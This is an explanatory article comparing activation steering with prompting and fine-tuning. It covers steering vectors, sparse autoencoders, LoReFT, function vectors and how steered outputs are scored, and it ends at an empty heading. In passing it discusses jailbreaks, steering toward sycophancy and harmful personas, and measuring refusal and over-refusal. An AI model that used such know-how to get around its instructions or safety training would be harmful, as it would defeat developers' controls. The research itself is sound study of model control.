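# How activation steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning for controlling language models

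## Three ways to control a language model

Activation steering (steering for short) is a way to control a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It edits the numbers the model computes on its way to each prediction. Two older techniques are much more widely used. Prompting puts instructions or examples into the model's input. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers the model keeps permanently. Steering leaves the input and the weights unchanged. It grew out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and took roughly its present form in 2022 and 2023.

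### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the results to the vector it received. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, usually written h. The model uses the last token's activation after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

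A language model's weights are the entries of its matrices, and they stay the same for every input after training. Its activations exist only while it runs and vary with the input.

Suppose a user announces that every meal should consist of dessert and asks what the model thinks. The developer wants an answer without flattery.

### Prompting

In prompting, the developer puts written instructions in the model's input, such as "Give your honest opinion and do not flatter the user" before the user's message. Chat models have a reserved place for standing instructions, the system prompt, and are trained to adapt their answers to it. Few-shot prompting uses worked examples, such as three short exchanges in which a user proposes something silly and the reply politely disagrees. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried both on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive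 Activation Addition*. In preliminary experiments, few-shot prompts changed the target behaviors less than system prompts did, and afterward they compared steering only with system prompts.

The extra text influences the answer through attention. At every layer, the activation of the answer token being processed produces a query vector, and the activation of each earlier token, including the added ones, produces a key vector. The better a key matches the query, the more information flows from the earlier token to the later one. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM* that this is the only way an instruction in the prompt can reach later tokens. The developer controls only the wording, so finding good wording is a task in itself. For *AxBench*, a benchmark in which prompting outperformed steering and fine-tuning, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a second language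 model write the prompt for each thing they wanted the first model to do.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning needs a set of example questions, each with the answer the developer would have liked. For the dessert question that might be a friendly reply explaining why the diet is a bad idea. Training then lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing these answers. For a question x and a wanted answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the usual loss is

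loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

During fine-tuning, the model receives a question and the correct answer up to some point, and the loss is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. A correct token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.9 adds 0.11. The training procedure calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the total loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more examples. If this works, the model is candid about diets and other topics with no instruction in its prompt.

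Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new behavior produces another complete copy of the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, a copy means 175 billion numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, and it has become a standard representative of fine-tuning in comparisons with steering. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

W → W + BA

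If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. GPT-3 has matrices with dimensions as high as 12,288. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers, but with r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and training begins from the unmodified model. After training, the developer can compute W + BA once and store the result, so the new model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting BA recovers W.

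Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The model RoBERTa-large averaged 88.9 after full fine-tuning of 355 million weights and 89.0 after LoRA training of 0.8 million. Those tests ask for classifications, so they are only indirect evidence of how well LoRA controls a behavior like flattery.

### Steering and DiffMean

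Steering requires a vector v, as long as an activation, that points in the direction of the behavior. While the model runs, the developer's code intercepts the activation h at some chosen layer and replaces it:

h → h + αv

The later layers then compute from the altered activation. The number α is the steering strength, so if v represents flattery, a positive α should produce more of it and a negative α less. When the code stops adding the vector, the model returns to its usual behavior.

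In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For example, they ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations and scaled the difference. They then added the result to the activations of another prompt at the same layer and let the model finish the text. When the prompt professed hatred, the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

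A vector computed from a single pair is noisy, though, and Panickssery and colleagues objected that the method worked for some behaviors and prompts but failed for others. They used hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question, followed once by the letter of the answer that showed the behavior and once by the letter of the opposite answer. They computed the difference between the activations at the two letters in each pair, then averaged across pairs. Because the two texts in a pair are the same up to the final letter, the subtraction cancels out whatever has to do with the question.

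The dessert question comes from their demonstration of steering sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, the model called the all-dessert diet a great idea at a strength of 2 and declined to recommend it at −2. The measured effect was more modest. On 50 multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-weight chat model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and 0.56 at a strength of −1. A strength of +1 also lowered the probability, to 0.60. Sycophancy moved the least of the seven behaviors in that test.

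Wu and colleagues use the name DiffMean for the general recipe, which does without pairing. One collects activations from texts that show the behavior and from texts that don't, and computes

v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

If there are equally many of both and they do come in pairs, the result is the same as averaging the differences within pairs.

Suppose activations have only two entries. Two flattering texts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 2), and two plain texts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with a mean of (2, 1). Then v = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). If the activation is (5, 3) when the model is about to answer the dessert question, a strength of −0.5 moves it to (3.5, 2.5), and a strength of −1 moves it to (2, 2), close to the plain examples. A strength of −2 moves it to (−1, 1), which is unlike the activations from any of the example texts,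 so there is no particular reason to expect the upper layers to turn it into sensible prose. Panickssery and colleagues found that large strengths made the text worse, and they kept to a limited range.

Strengths from different papers are hard to compare directly because the size of the edit also depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues rescale v to length one, which makes it about (0.95, 0.32) in the example, so that α alone sets the size of the edit. Adding a fixed vector at a fixed strength shifts every activation by the same amount, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the effect on the next token also depends on the starting activation and on the computation in the remaining layers.

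### Features from sparse autoencoders

DiffMean requires someone to know in advance which behavior they are after and to have examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that finds directions without labels. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation x into a long list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, almost all of them zero, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from them:

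x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed vector and each dᵢ is the direction for one feature. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the feature values, and the second penalty keeps most feature values at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. The features come without names, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate a feature to decide what it represents.

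To steer with a feature, Wu and colleagues use its decoder direction dᵢ as the steering vector v and add αdᵢ to the activation as before. Templeton and colleagues instead clamped features, fixing fᵢ at a chosen value whatever the text, so the size of the edit depends on how active the feature already was. They found many features, including some for sycophancy. According to *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a summary from the United Nations University, clamping a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its normal level exaggerated that behavior in Claude 3 Sonnet's answers. To get a plainer answer about dessert, one would reduce the same feature's activation.

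### LoReFT

LoReFT, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, trains like fine-tuning and edits activations like steering. The model's weights stay frozen. At chosen layers and tokens, LoReFT changes the activation h as follows:

h → h + Rᵀ(Mh + b − Rh)

(The original notation uses W instead of M.) R is a matrix with a few rows, all of length one and perpendicular to each other. Rh gives the position of h along the directions of those rows, and Mh + b gives the position it should have instead. The edit multiplies the difference by Rᵀ and adds the result to h. The part of h outside those directions doesn't change. R, M and b are trained on example answers with the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning.

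With two-entry activations, a single direction, R = (1, 0), M = (0, 0) and b = 2, the edit sets the first entry to 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The flattering activation changes from (5, 3) to (2, 3), and the plain one changes from (1, 2) to (2, 2). The first entry therefore falls by 3 in the flattering activation and rises by 1 in the plain one, whereas a steering vector would shift both activations by the same amount. When M is not zero, the target depends on h.

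This flexibility requires more trained parameters than a steering vector, but 15 to 65 times fewer than LoRA, according to *ReFT*. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the count as about 2rn for LoReFT, where n is the length of an activation and r is the number of directions, and n + 1 for a steering vector and its strength. For GPT-2-XL with r = 4, a common setting, that is about 12,800 parameters for LoReFT and 1,601 for a steering vector.

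Researchers generally classify LoReFT as fine-tuning. *AxBench* does so, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) groups the ReFT family with LoRA because both learn from complete example answers. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, a relative of LoReFT that trains a single direction, but they classify it as steering. Comparisons that follow these labels therefore credit LoReFT's results to fine-tuning and ReFT-r1's to steering, although both methods train an edit to activations on example answers.

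### The case for steering

Turner and colleagues made a steering vector from only two short prompts, whereas fine-tuning usually requires a dataset of answers and a round of training. The vector's strength is a number, so in principle a developer can turn a behavior up or down by degrees, which is awkward to do by rewording a prompt. Wu and colleagues give two further motives for the research. The first is that prompted and fine-tuned models are hard to interpret, while researchers can examine a steering vector and compare it with others. The second is jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to disregard its instructions or its training. A user can write a message that contradicts the system prompt but cannot delete a vector that the developer's code adds at every token, though a clever message might still counteract the vector's effect.

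Turner and colleagues also suspected that steering could bring out abilities that no prompt reaches. They imagined a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Because its training text contains no eloquent mathematics, the model correctly assigns it a low probability. Perhaps no prompt will produce it, but adding a vector for eloquence in a mathematical context might. Head-to-head experiments have since tested the practical claims for steering, mostly against prompting. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of the three approaches, found only limited comparison with fine-tuning.

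## What a prompt changes inside the model

An instruction reaches later tokens only through attention, so its whole effect on the answer passes through those tokens' activations. In this sense, prompting already edits activations, and the model computes the edit itself. In 2023, several groups of researchers tested how simple this edit is by trying to record it as a single vector, delete the prompt, and get the same behavior by inserting the vector.

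### Vectors extracted from examples

The first experiments used few-shot prompts, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed that the early layers compress the examples into the activation of the last arrow, and that the later layers apply the result to "Corn". To keep "Corn" from influencing this activation, they replaced it with an unrelated word, "Plum", ran the model, and saved the arrow's activation at a layer L. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation at layer L with the saved one, which they called a task vector. Unlike a steering vector, which is added to an activation, a task vector replaces it.

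The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, in seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With no examples, the models scored 10–20% on average. With the task vector, they kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy. Results varied widely across models and tasks. When putting verbs into the past tense, LLaMA 13B scored 1% with neither examples nor the vector, 100% with the vector and 98% with examples. When translating from English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scored 10%, 26% and 76% under the same three conditions.

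A model that sees only "Corn →" cannot tell that the question is about color, so it scores low without examples mostly because it lacks a description of the task. The vector supplies that description, and the weights already contain the knowledge that corn is yellow. Hendel and colleagues also left the examples in the prompt and inserted a vector from a different task. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from the uppercase task, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks it followed the vector 78% and 95% of the time, although it could still attend to the examples.

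Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that produce such a vector. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which look up earlier tokens separately and each add their own output to the activation. For each head, Todd and colleagues averaged the output at the last token over many ten-example prompts for a task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, which demonstrate nothing, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. If the probability of the correct answer rose, that head was carrying information about the task. They ranked the heads by this effect across all tasks and summed the averages of the top ones:

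v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ

Here āⱼ is the average output of head j for the task, and k is 10 for GPT-J (6 billion weights) and 100 for Llama 2 70B. The function vector v is added to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers.

With no examples in the prompt, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so these are percentages of those questions. On 34 other tasks, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word x means" with the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

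Function vectors did worse on tasks with two steps, such as picking the last word in a list and then transforming it. When the transformation was making the word plural, GPT-J scored 90% with ten examples in the prompt and 28% with the function vector. Todd and colleagues also built vectors for these tasks by arithmetic. To get a vector for "capital of the last country", they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "capital of the first country" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". This vector scored 60%, against 32% for the ten-example prompt. Vectors built this way beat the prompt on three of eight such tasks and did much worse on most of the others.

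Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou introduced in-context vectors in the same year and presented them as a more effective and controllable form of learning from examples. To build a vector, they record the model's activations on pairs of texts, such as a rude sentence and its polite rewrite, and take the main direction of the differences. They then scale the vector by a strength parameter and add it at every layer and every token, so the prompt no longer needs to contain the examples.

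*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) retested function vectors and in-context vectors on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat. Function vectors did better on all four word tasks. When capitalizing a word, the model scored 28.8% unaided and 97.1% with the function vector. With the in-context vector, it scored 25.9% using the original extraction method and 66.5% using a different format for the example pairs. The ranking was reversed on tone. The model succeeded at turning bad reviews into positive text 23.8% of the time unaided, 15.4% with the function vector and 86.5% with the best in-context vector. The last figure should be discounted, because the graders skipped the most repetitive outputs and the vector made the text much more repetitive overall. Example pairs in the original format gave more fluent text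 but a weaker effect.

Brumley and colleagues compared both vectors with a model given no examples and concluded that neither could replace few-shot prompting in general. They attribute the difference between the vectors to where the model represents each task. A few attention heads carry a task like capitalization, so a sum over heads can capture it, but they found no small set of heads that strongly affects a change of tone.

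*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if its accuracy is close to that of the few-shot prompt and higher than that of a prompt without examples. Pythia's Spanish vector fails this test. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe how examples and steering combine when a developer uses both. They treat the model as assigning a probability p to a concept, for instance that it should answer as a psychopath would. They call p the model's belief. In Bayesian statistics, a belief starts from a prior and moves as evidence comes in, and the two add up if one writes the belief as log odds, log(p / (1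 − p)). Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt are evidence and that steering shifts the prior:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γNˢ

N is the number of examples and α is the steering strength. (The original notation uses m for the strength and 1 − α for the exponent s.) The log odds with no examples and no steering are b, each unit of steering strength adds a, and γ and s determine how quickly the log odds rise with the number of examples. Because s is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

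Suppose b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. With no examples and no steering, p is about 2%. Sixteen examples add 4 to the log odds, which brings them to 0 and p to 50%. At a steering strength of 1, four examples are enough to reach 50%. The same vector barely changes p when the log odds are far from zero in either direction, but near zero it moves p from 12% to 50%. A small change in steering strength or prompt length can therefore flip the behavior.

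To test the formula, they used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each about a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 examples of answers in character, added DiffMean vectors at various strengths, and fitted the formula's four constants. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

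The formula fits well for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilist ones, but not at larger strengths. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The concepts tested have only two sides, all the vectors were computed the same way, and the formula describes averages over many questions better than individual answers. Its N is the number of examples in the prompt, so it has no term for a written instruction such as "do not flatter the user". Bigelow and colleagues could not explain why vectors computed from prompts with several examples, rescaled to the same length, had a weaker effect than vectors computed from a single question.

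### A prompt as a change of weights

The belief formula predicts how far a prompt moves the output and leaves open what happens in the layers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out an exact equivalent for a simplified layer in which attention feeds directly into the feed-forward network. Let a be the attention output at some token when the instruction is absent, and let δ be the change in that output when the instruction is present. The feed-forward network first multiplies its input by a matrix W, so with the instruction it computes W(a + δ). One gets the same result with no instruction by changing W to W + ΔW, where

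ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, which is the missing part. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, a is (1, 2) and the instruction changes it to (3, 1). Then δ = (2, −1), ‖a‖² = 5, and ΔW has rows (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4). Applied to (1, 2), it gives (2, −1), as required. In the notation of LoRA this is an update of rank 1, with B = Wδ and A = aᵀ / ‖a‖². Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change to W that does the job.

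A prompt's effect resembles fine-tuning less than the formula suggests. Both a and δ vary from token to token, so ΔW does too, whereas fine-tuning stores one change for all inputs. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes ΔW. The formula also works for any δ, however it arose, so the existence of such an update is no evidence that a prompt acts like training. Their paper has a stronger result for a special case, in which attention omits its usual normalization, the weights have suitable values and the prompt consists of input–output pairs. The update then equals one step of gradient descent on those pairs, the procedure that fine-tuning uses. This proves that a transformer could learn from a prompt in this way, but leaves largely open whether trained models do.

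Real layers also pass the attention output around the feed-forward network, along the residual stream. There the equivalent of a prompt has two parts, a change to the weight matrix and an added vector, and Dherin and colleagues compare the added vector to a steering vector. Their simplified attention also makes clear how the effect of an instruction depends on the token that receives it:

δ = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

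The bracket depends only on the instruction, whose tokens supply the keys kᵢ and the values vᵢ, the information to be passed on. The query q comes from the token being processed, so one instruction changes different tokens by different amounts. A steering vector at fixed strength has no equivalent of q.

### Steering that copies a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte measured this variation in ordinary chat models. They had a model answer a question under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic, and recorded the activations of the answer's tokens. Then they ran the model over the same question and the same answer without the instruction, and subtracted:

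Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

for every answer token i. The size of Δᵢ turned out to be very uneven. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the sycophancy instruction strongly changed the activations at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become flattering or not, and left many others nearly untouched. The layers differed as well. In some, the instruction contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

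Adding αv at every token would reproduce the prompt's effect only if every Δᵢ had the same direction and the same length. Heyman and Vandeputte kept the assumption of a single direction and dropped the one about length. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models let the activation itself determine the strength:

h → h + α · ReLU(h·w + b) · v

The function ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the vector w, the number b and the direction v, while α still controls the overall strength. Suppose w = (0.5, 0) and b = −1. For the activation h = (5, 3), w·h + b = 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the model adds 1.5αv. For h = (1, 2), the result is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the model adds nothing. The design imitates attention, with h as the query and w in place of the missing instruction's key. Wherever the ReLU is positive, the edit adds a rank-1 matrix times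 h plus a fixed vector, the same two components that Dherin and colleagues derived.

To make training data, the model answers questions while prompted with the instruction, and automatic judges discard answers that make little sense or don't show the behavior. The PSR model thus learns only from cases where prompting worked, so it could outperform the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte compared two objectives. The first minimizes the mean squared error (MSE) between the steered and prompted activations in the steered layer and all later layers. The second, log-likelihood, raises the probability of the prompted answer, as fine-tuning does, and doesn't constrain the intermediate activations. They also trained versions that edit one layer and others that edit every layer.

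The experiments covered three benchmarks. *Persona Vectors* measures how strongly a model's answers show a trait such as sycophancy, with a score out of 100. Heyman and Vandeputte report this score at the steering strength where the steered answers are as coherent as the prompted ones. IFEval uses a script to check whether answers obey instructions such as "use no commas" or "answer in German", and its score is a percentage. *AxBench* tests 500 concepts, with a score from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance. For each benchmark, the table gives results for the objective that worked better on average for the all-layer PSR models, which was MSE on *Persona Vectors* and *AxBench* and log-likelihood on IFEval.

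| Benchmark | Model | Prompting | Constant vector, all layers | PSR, one layer | PSR, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Vectors* | Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 95.8 | 66.8 | 92.5 |
| *Persona Vectors* | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 91.3 | 74.7 | 96.4 |
| *Persona Vectors* | Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.6 | 60.9 | 83.9 |
| IFEval | Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| IFEval | Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 36.9 | 54.9 | 68.7 |
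| IFEval | Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| IFEval | Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 50.4 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| *AxBench* | Gemma 2 2B | 0.731 | 0.783 | 0.367 | 0.871 |
| *AxBench* | Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 1.053 | 0.900 | 1.120 |

On *Persona Vectors*, the all-layer PSR models outscored prompting in all three language models, though by a point or less in the two Llama models. Much of the gain over older steering comes from editing every layer. A DiffMean vector at one layer scored only about 30 to 35, while a constant vector trained for all layers did about as well as PSR. Varying the strength matters more when the edit is confined to one layer, where PSR reached 74.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and a constant vector trained with the same objective reached 50.1.

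PSR falls short of prompting on IFEval, where the all-layer version averaged about 68% over the four models and prompting about 72%. On Gemma 2 9B, it trailed by almost 14 points and wrote less coherent answers. Part of the gap arises because five of the instruction types contain a number or some other detail, such as "include three sections", and a PSR model trained for the type as a whole cannot represent "three". Without those five types, the all-layer version beat prompting in three of the four models. But for several instructions the MSE hardly fell during training, which suggests that a single direction cannot reproduce what the prompt does. Training with log-likelihood probably does better here because it can reach the same answer another way. Heyman and Vandeputte also fixed α at 1 on this benchmark, so tuning it might have helped.

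On *AxBench*, the all-layer PSR models outscored prompting by 0.14 on the smaller Gemma model and by 0.045 on the larger one. They expressed the concepts more strongly, but on the smaller model their answers were less relevant to the question, scoring 1.43 out of 2 against 1.76 for prompting. The training answers for this benchmark came from a stronger language model, not from Gemma, so PSR may have learned from better answers than a prompted Gemma would write. This makes the benchmark a less direct test of how well PSR copies a prompt.

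Heyman and Vandeputte also compared activations, because a high score doesn't establish that the edit works the way a prompt does. They divided the distance between steered and prompted activations by the distance between unsteered and prompted activations, so a ratio of 1 means steering brought the activations no closer to the prompted ones. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the all-layer PSR model trained with MSE came very close to the prompt. From layer 10 onward, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by a differently worded instruction to be sycophantic. Methods that edit one layer had ratios above 1 at that layer and below 1 at later layers, possibly because the later layers partly corrected the edit.

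The vectors are harder to interpret. All-layer PSR and all-layer constant steering both ended up near the prompted activations, yet the vectors they learned for the same layer had little in common. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the vector at one layer can compensate for the others and needn't match what the prompt contributes there. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest studying a prompt's effect by replacing the instruction at one layer at a time and leaving it in place for the others.

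## How controlled answers are scored

To compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering, researchers score a model's answers. Early steering studies often measured the probability of a fixed answer. Many recent comparisons use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against written criteria. These measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a method worked or which of two methods worked better.

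### Multiple-choice probabilities

In the older approach, the model sees a question with two lettered options, one of which shows the behavior. The researcher looks up the probability that the model assigns to that option, averages it over many questions, and repeats the measurement with steering:

effect = (average probability with steering) − (average probability without it)

Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector lowered the average probability from 0.63 to 0.56, an effect of −0.07. Other researchers compare logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two options' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. The difference rises by 0.41 when one option's probability goes from 0.50 to 0.60, and by 0.70 when it goes from 0.98 to 0.99.

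This measure takes little compute, needs no judge and picks up small changes, but it covers only the choice of a letter. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where such a choice was misleading. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B Chat a system prompt under which it must never let users change it, then added a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept such changes. When they asked whether it authorized a more formal tone and offered "yes" and "no" options, the steered model chose "yes". Without the options, it replied to the same question that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. A possible reason is that the vector came from activations at the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, so it may suit that format better than ordinary conversation. The example covers only one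 question, so it doesn't establish how often the two formats give different results.

A single free-form answer can also be misleading. In another test, Pres and colleagues combined a steering vector for myopia, the preference for immediate rewards, with a system prompt that encouraged long-term thinking. The model had to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. It wrote that it preferred the "latter" option, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them. A different random draw could easily have produced the myopic answer, so this answer alone is weak evidence that steering failed.

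Pres and colleagues proposed measuring the likelihood of whole answers. For each of 50 open-ended questions, they had GPT-4 write one answer that showed the behavior and one that showed its opposite, then measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each. They reported the two changes separately because a vector can promote a behavior, suppress its opposite, or do neither. On the quarter of answers where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, the myopia vector lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of the farsighted answers by 0.05, but also lowered that of the myopic ones by 0.02. The sycophancy vector changed both by only 0.01. The method depends on answers written by GPT-4, which Llama might never produce itself.

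### The three-part judge score

*AxBench* grades the text that the model actually writes. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a concert review, while the method under test tries to work in an unrelated concept, such as baseball. The judge then gives the answer three grades, each 0, 1 or 2:

- concept: whether the answer expresses the concept not at all, partly or clearly
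- instruction: whether the answer is unrelated, loosely related or directly related to the request
- fluency: whether the text is broken, awkward or fluent

If C, I and F are the three grades, the score for the answer is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. For grades of 2, 1 and 2, the sum in the denominator is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, so the score is 1.5. The harmonic mean can differ a lot from the ordinary mean:

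| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An answer can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and the benchmark averages these scores over all answers. Averaging the grades before taking their harmonic mean can give a different result. For example, if half of a method's answers have grades of 2, 2 and 0 and the other half have 0, 2 and 2, the average grades are 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. The benchmark gives this method 0 because every answer scores 0.

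The formula penalizes steering that is too strong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the example of steering a model to use emojis when it answers "What is machine learning?" With too little steering, the model gives a normal definition without emojis. With the right amount, it adds a couple of emojis, and with too much, it writes only emojis. On the *AxBench* scale, the normal definition would get 0 for concept and the row of emojis 0 for fluency, so both would score 0 overall. Once the concept grade reaches 2, a stronger vector cannot raise it further and can only lower the other two grades. The score therefore tends to peak at a moderate strength, and comparisons usually report it at or near that peak.

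### Curves of control against capability

None of the three grades covers correctness. An answer to a math question can be fluent, on topic and full of baseball, and still give the wrong number. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety to the judge's grades, and ran them at a range of steering strengths. For each test, they computed

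degradation(α) = (score without steering) − (score at strength α)

A positive value means steering made the model worse. Plotting the degradation against the concept grade gives each method a curve with one point per strength. A prompt has no strength to vary, so it appears as a single point.

The curve and the harmonic mean can rank two methods differently. Suppose the unsteered model solves 60% of a set of math problems and, for simplicity, that all answers from the same method at the same strength get the same grades.

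| Method and strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| A, high | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30% |
| B, low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 59% |
| B, high | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 55% |

With each method at its best strength, A has a higher harmonic mean than B, 2 against 1.5. But on the curve of concept against math, B loses less at both levels of control: 1 percentage point where A loses 10, and 5 points where A loses 30. A developer of a story-writing program may care more about A's fluency, while a developer of a homework tutor would want B.

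Yang and colleagues found such a disagreement on two Gemma 2 models. All-layer PSR again beat prompting on the three-part score. But when they counted a wider range of side effects, every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. PSR may still be better for some purposes, because it reached levels of concept expression that the prompt did not.

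Curves are harder to compare when there are several side effects, because someone has to decide how much each one counts. Yang and colleagues rescaled eleven degradations to a common range and took a plain average, so a rescaled loss in mathematics counts as much as an equal loss in resistance to jailbreaks. Different weights could change how the methods rank. Two curves can also cross, in which case the better method depends on how much control the developer needs. Each strength also requires a full round of testing, which takes a lot of work, and Yang and colleagues ran the more demanding tests on only 50 of their 500 concepts.

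### Metrics for particular behaviors

Some behaviors can be measured more directly. When Turner and colleagues steered a model toward weddings, they counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon" in its output. Pres and colleagues object that this works for topics but not for abstract behaviors, which have no typical vocabulary. The scripted checks in IFEval are another direct measurement.

Measuring refusal takes two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A steering vector that made a model refuse everything would have an attack success rate of 0% but a false refusal rate of 100%. Yang and colleagues measured refusal with JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, and used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to grade the responses, so the refusal rates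 can include grading errors.

For social bias, they used BBQ, a set of questions whose score is positive or negative depending on whether the answers follow stereotypes or go against them. They replaced each score s with −|s|, so that bias in either direction lowers the score. If steering changed the original score from 0.1 to −0.3, the degradation would be −0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.2. Without the conversion, a vector that replaced one bias with a larger opposite one might look like an improvement.

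### How reliable the judge is

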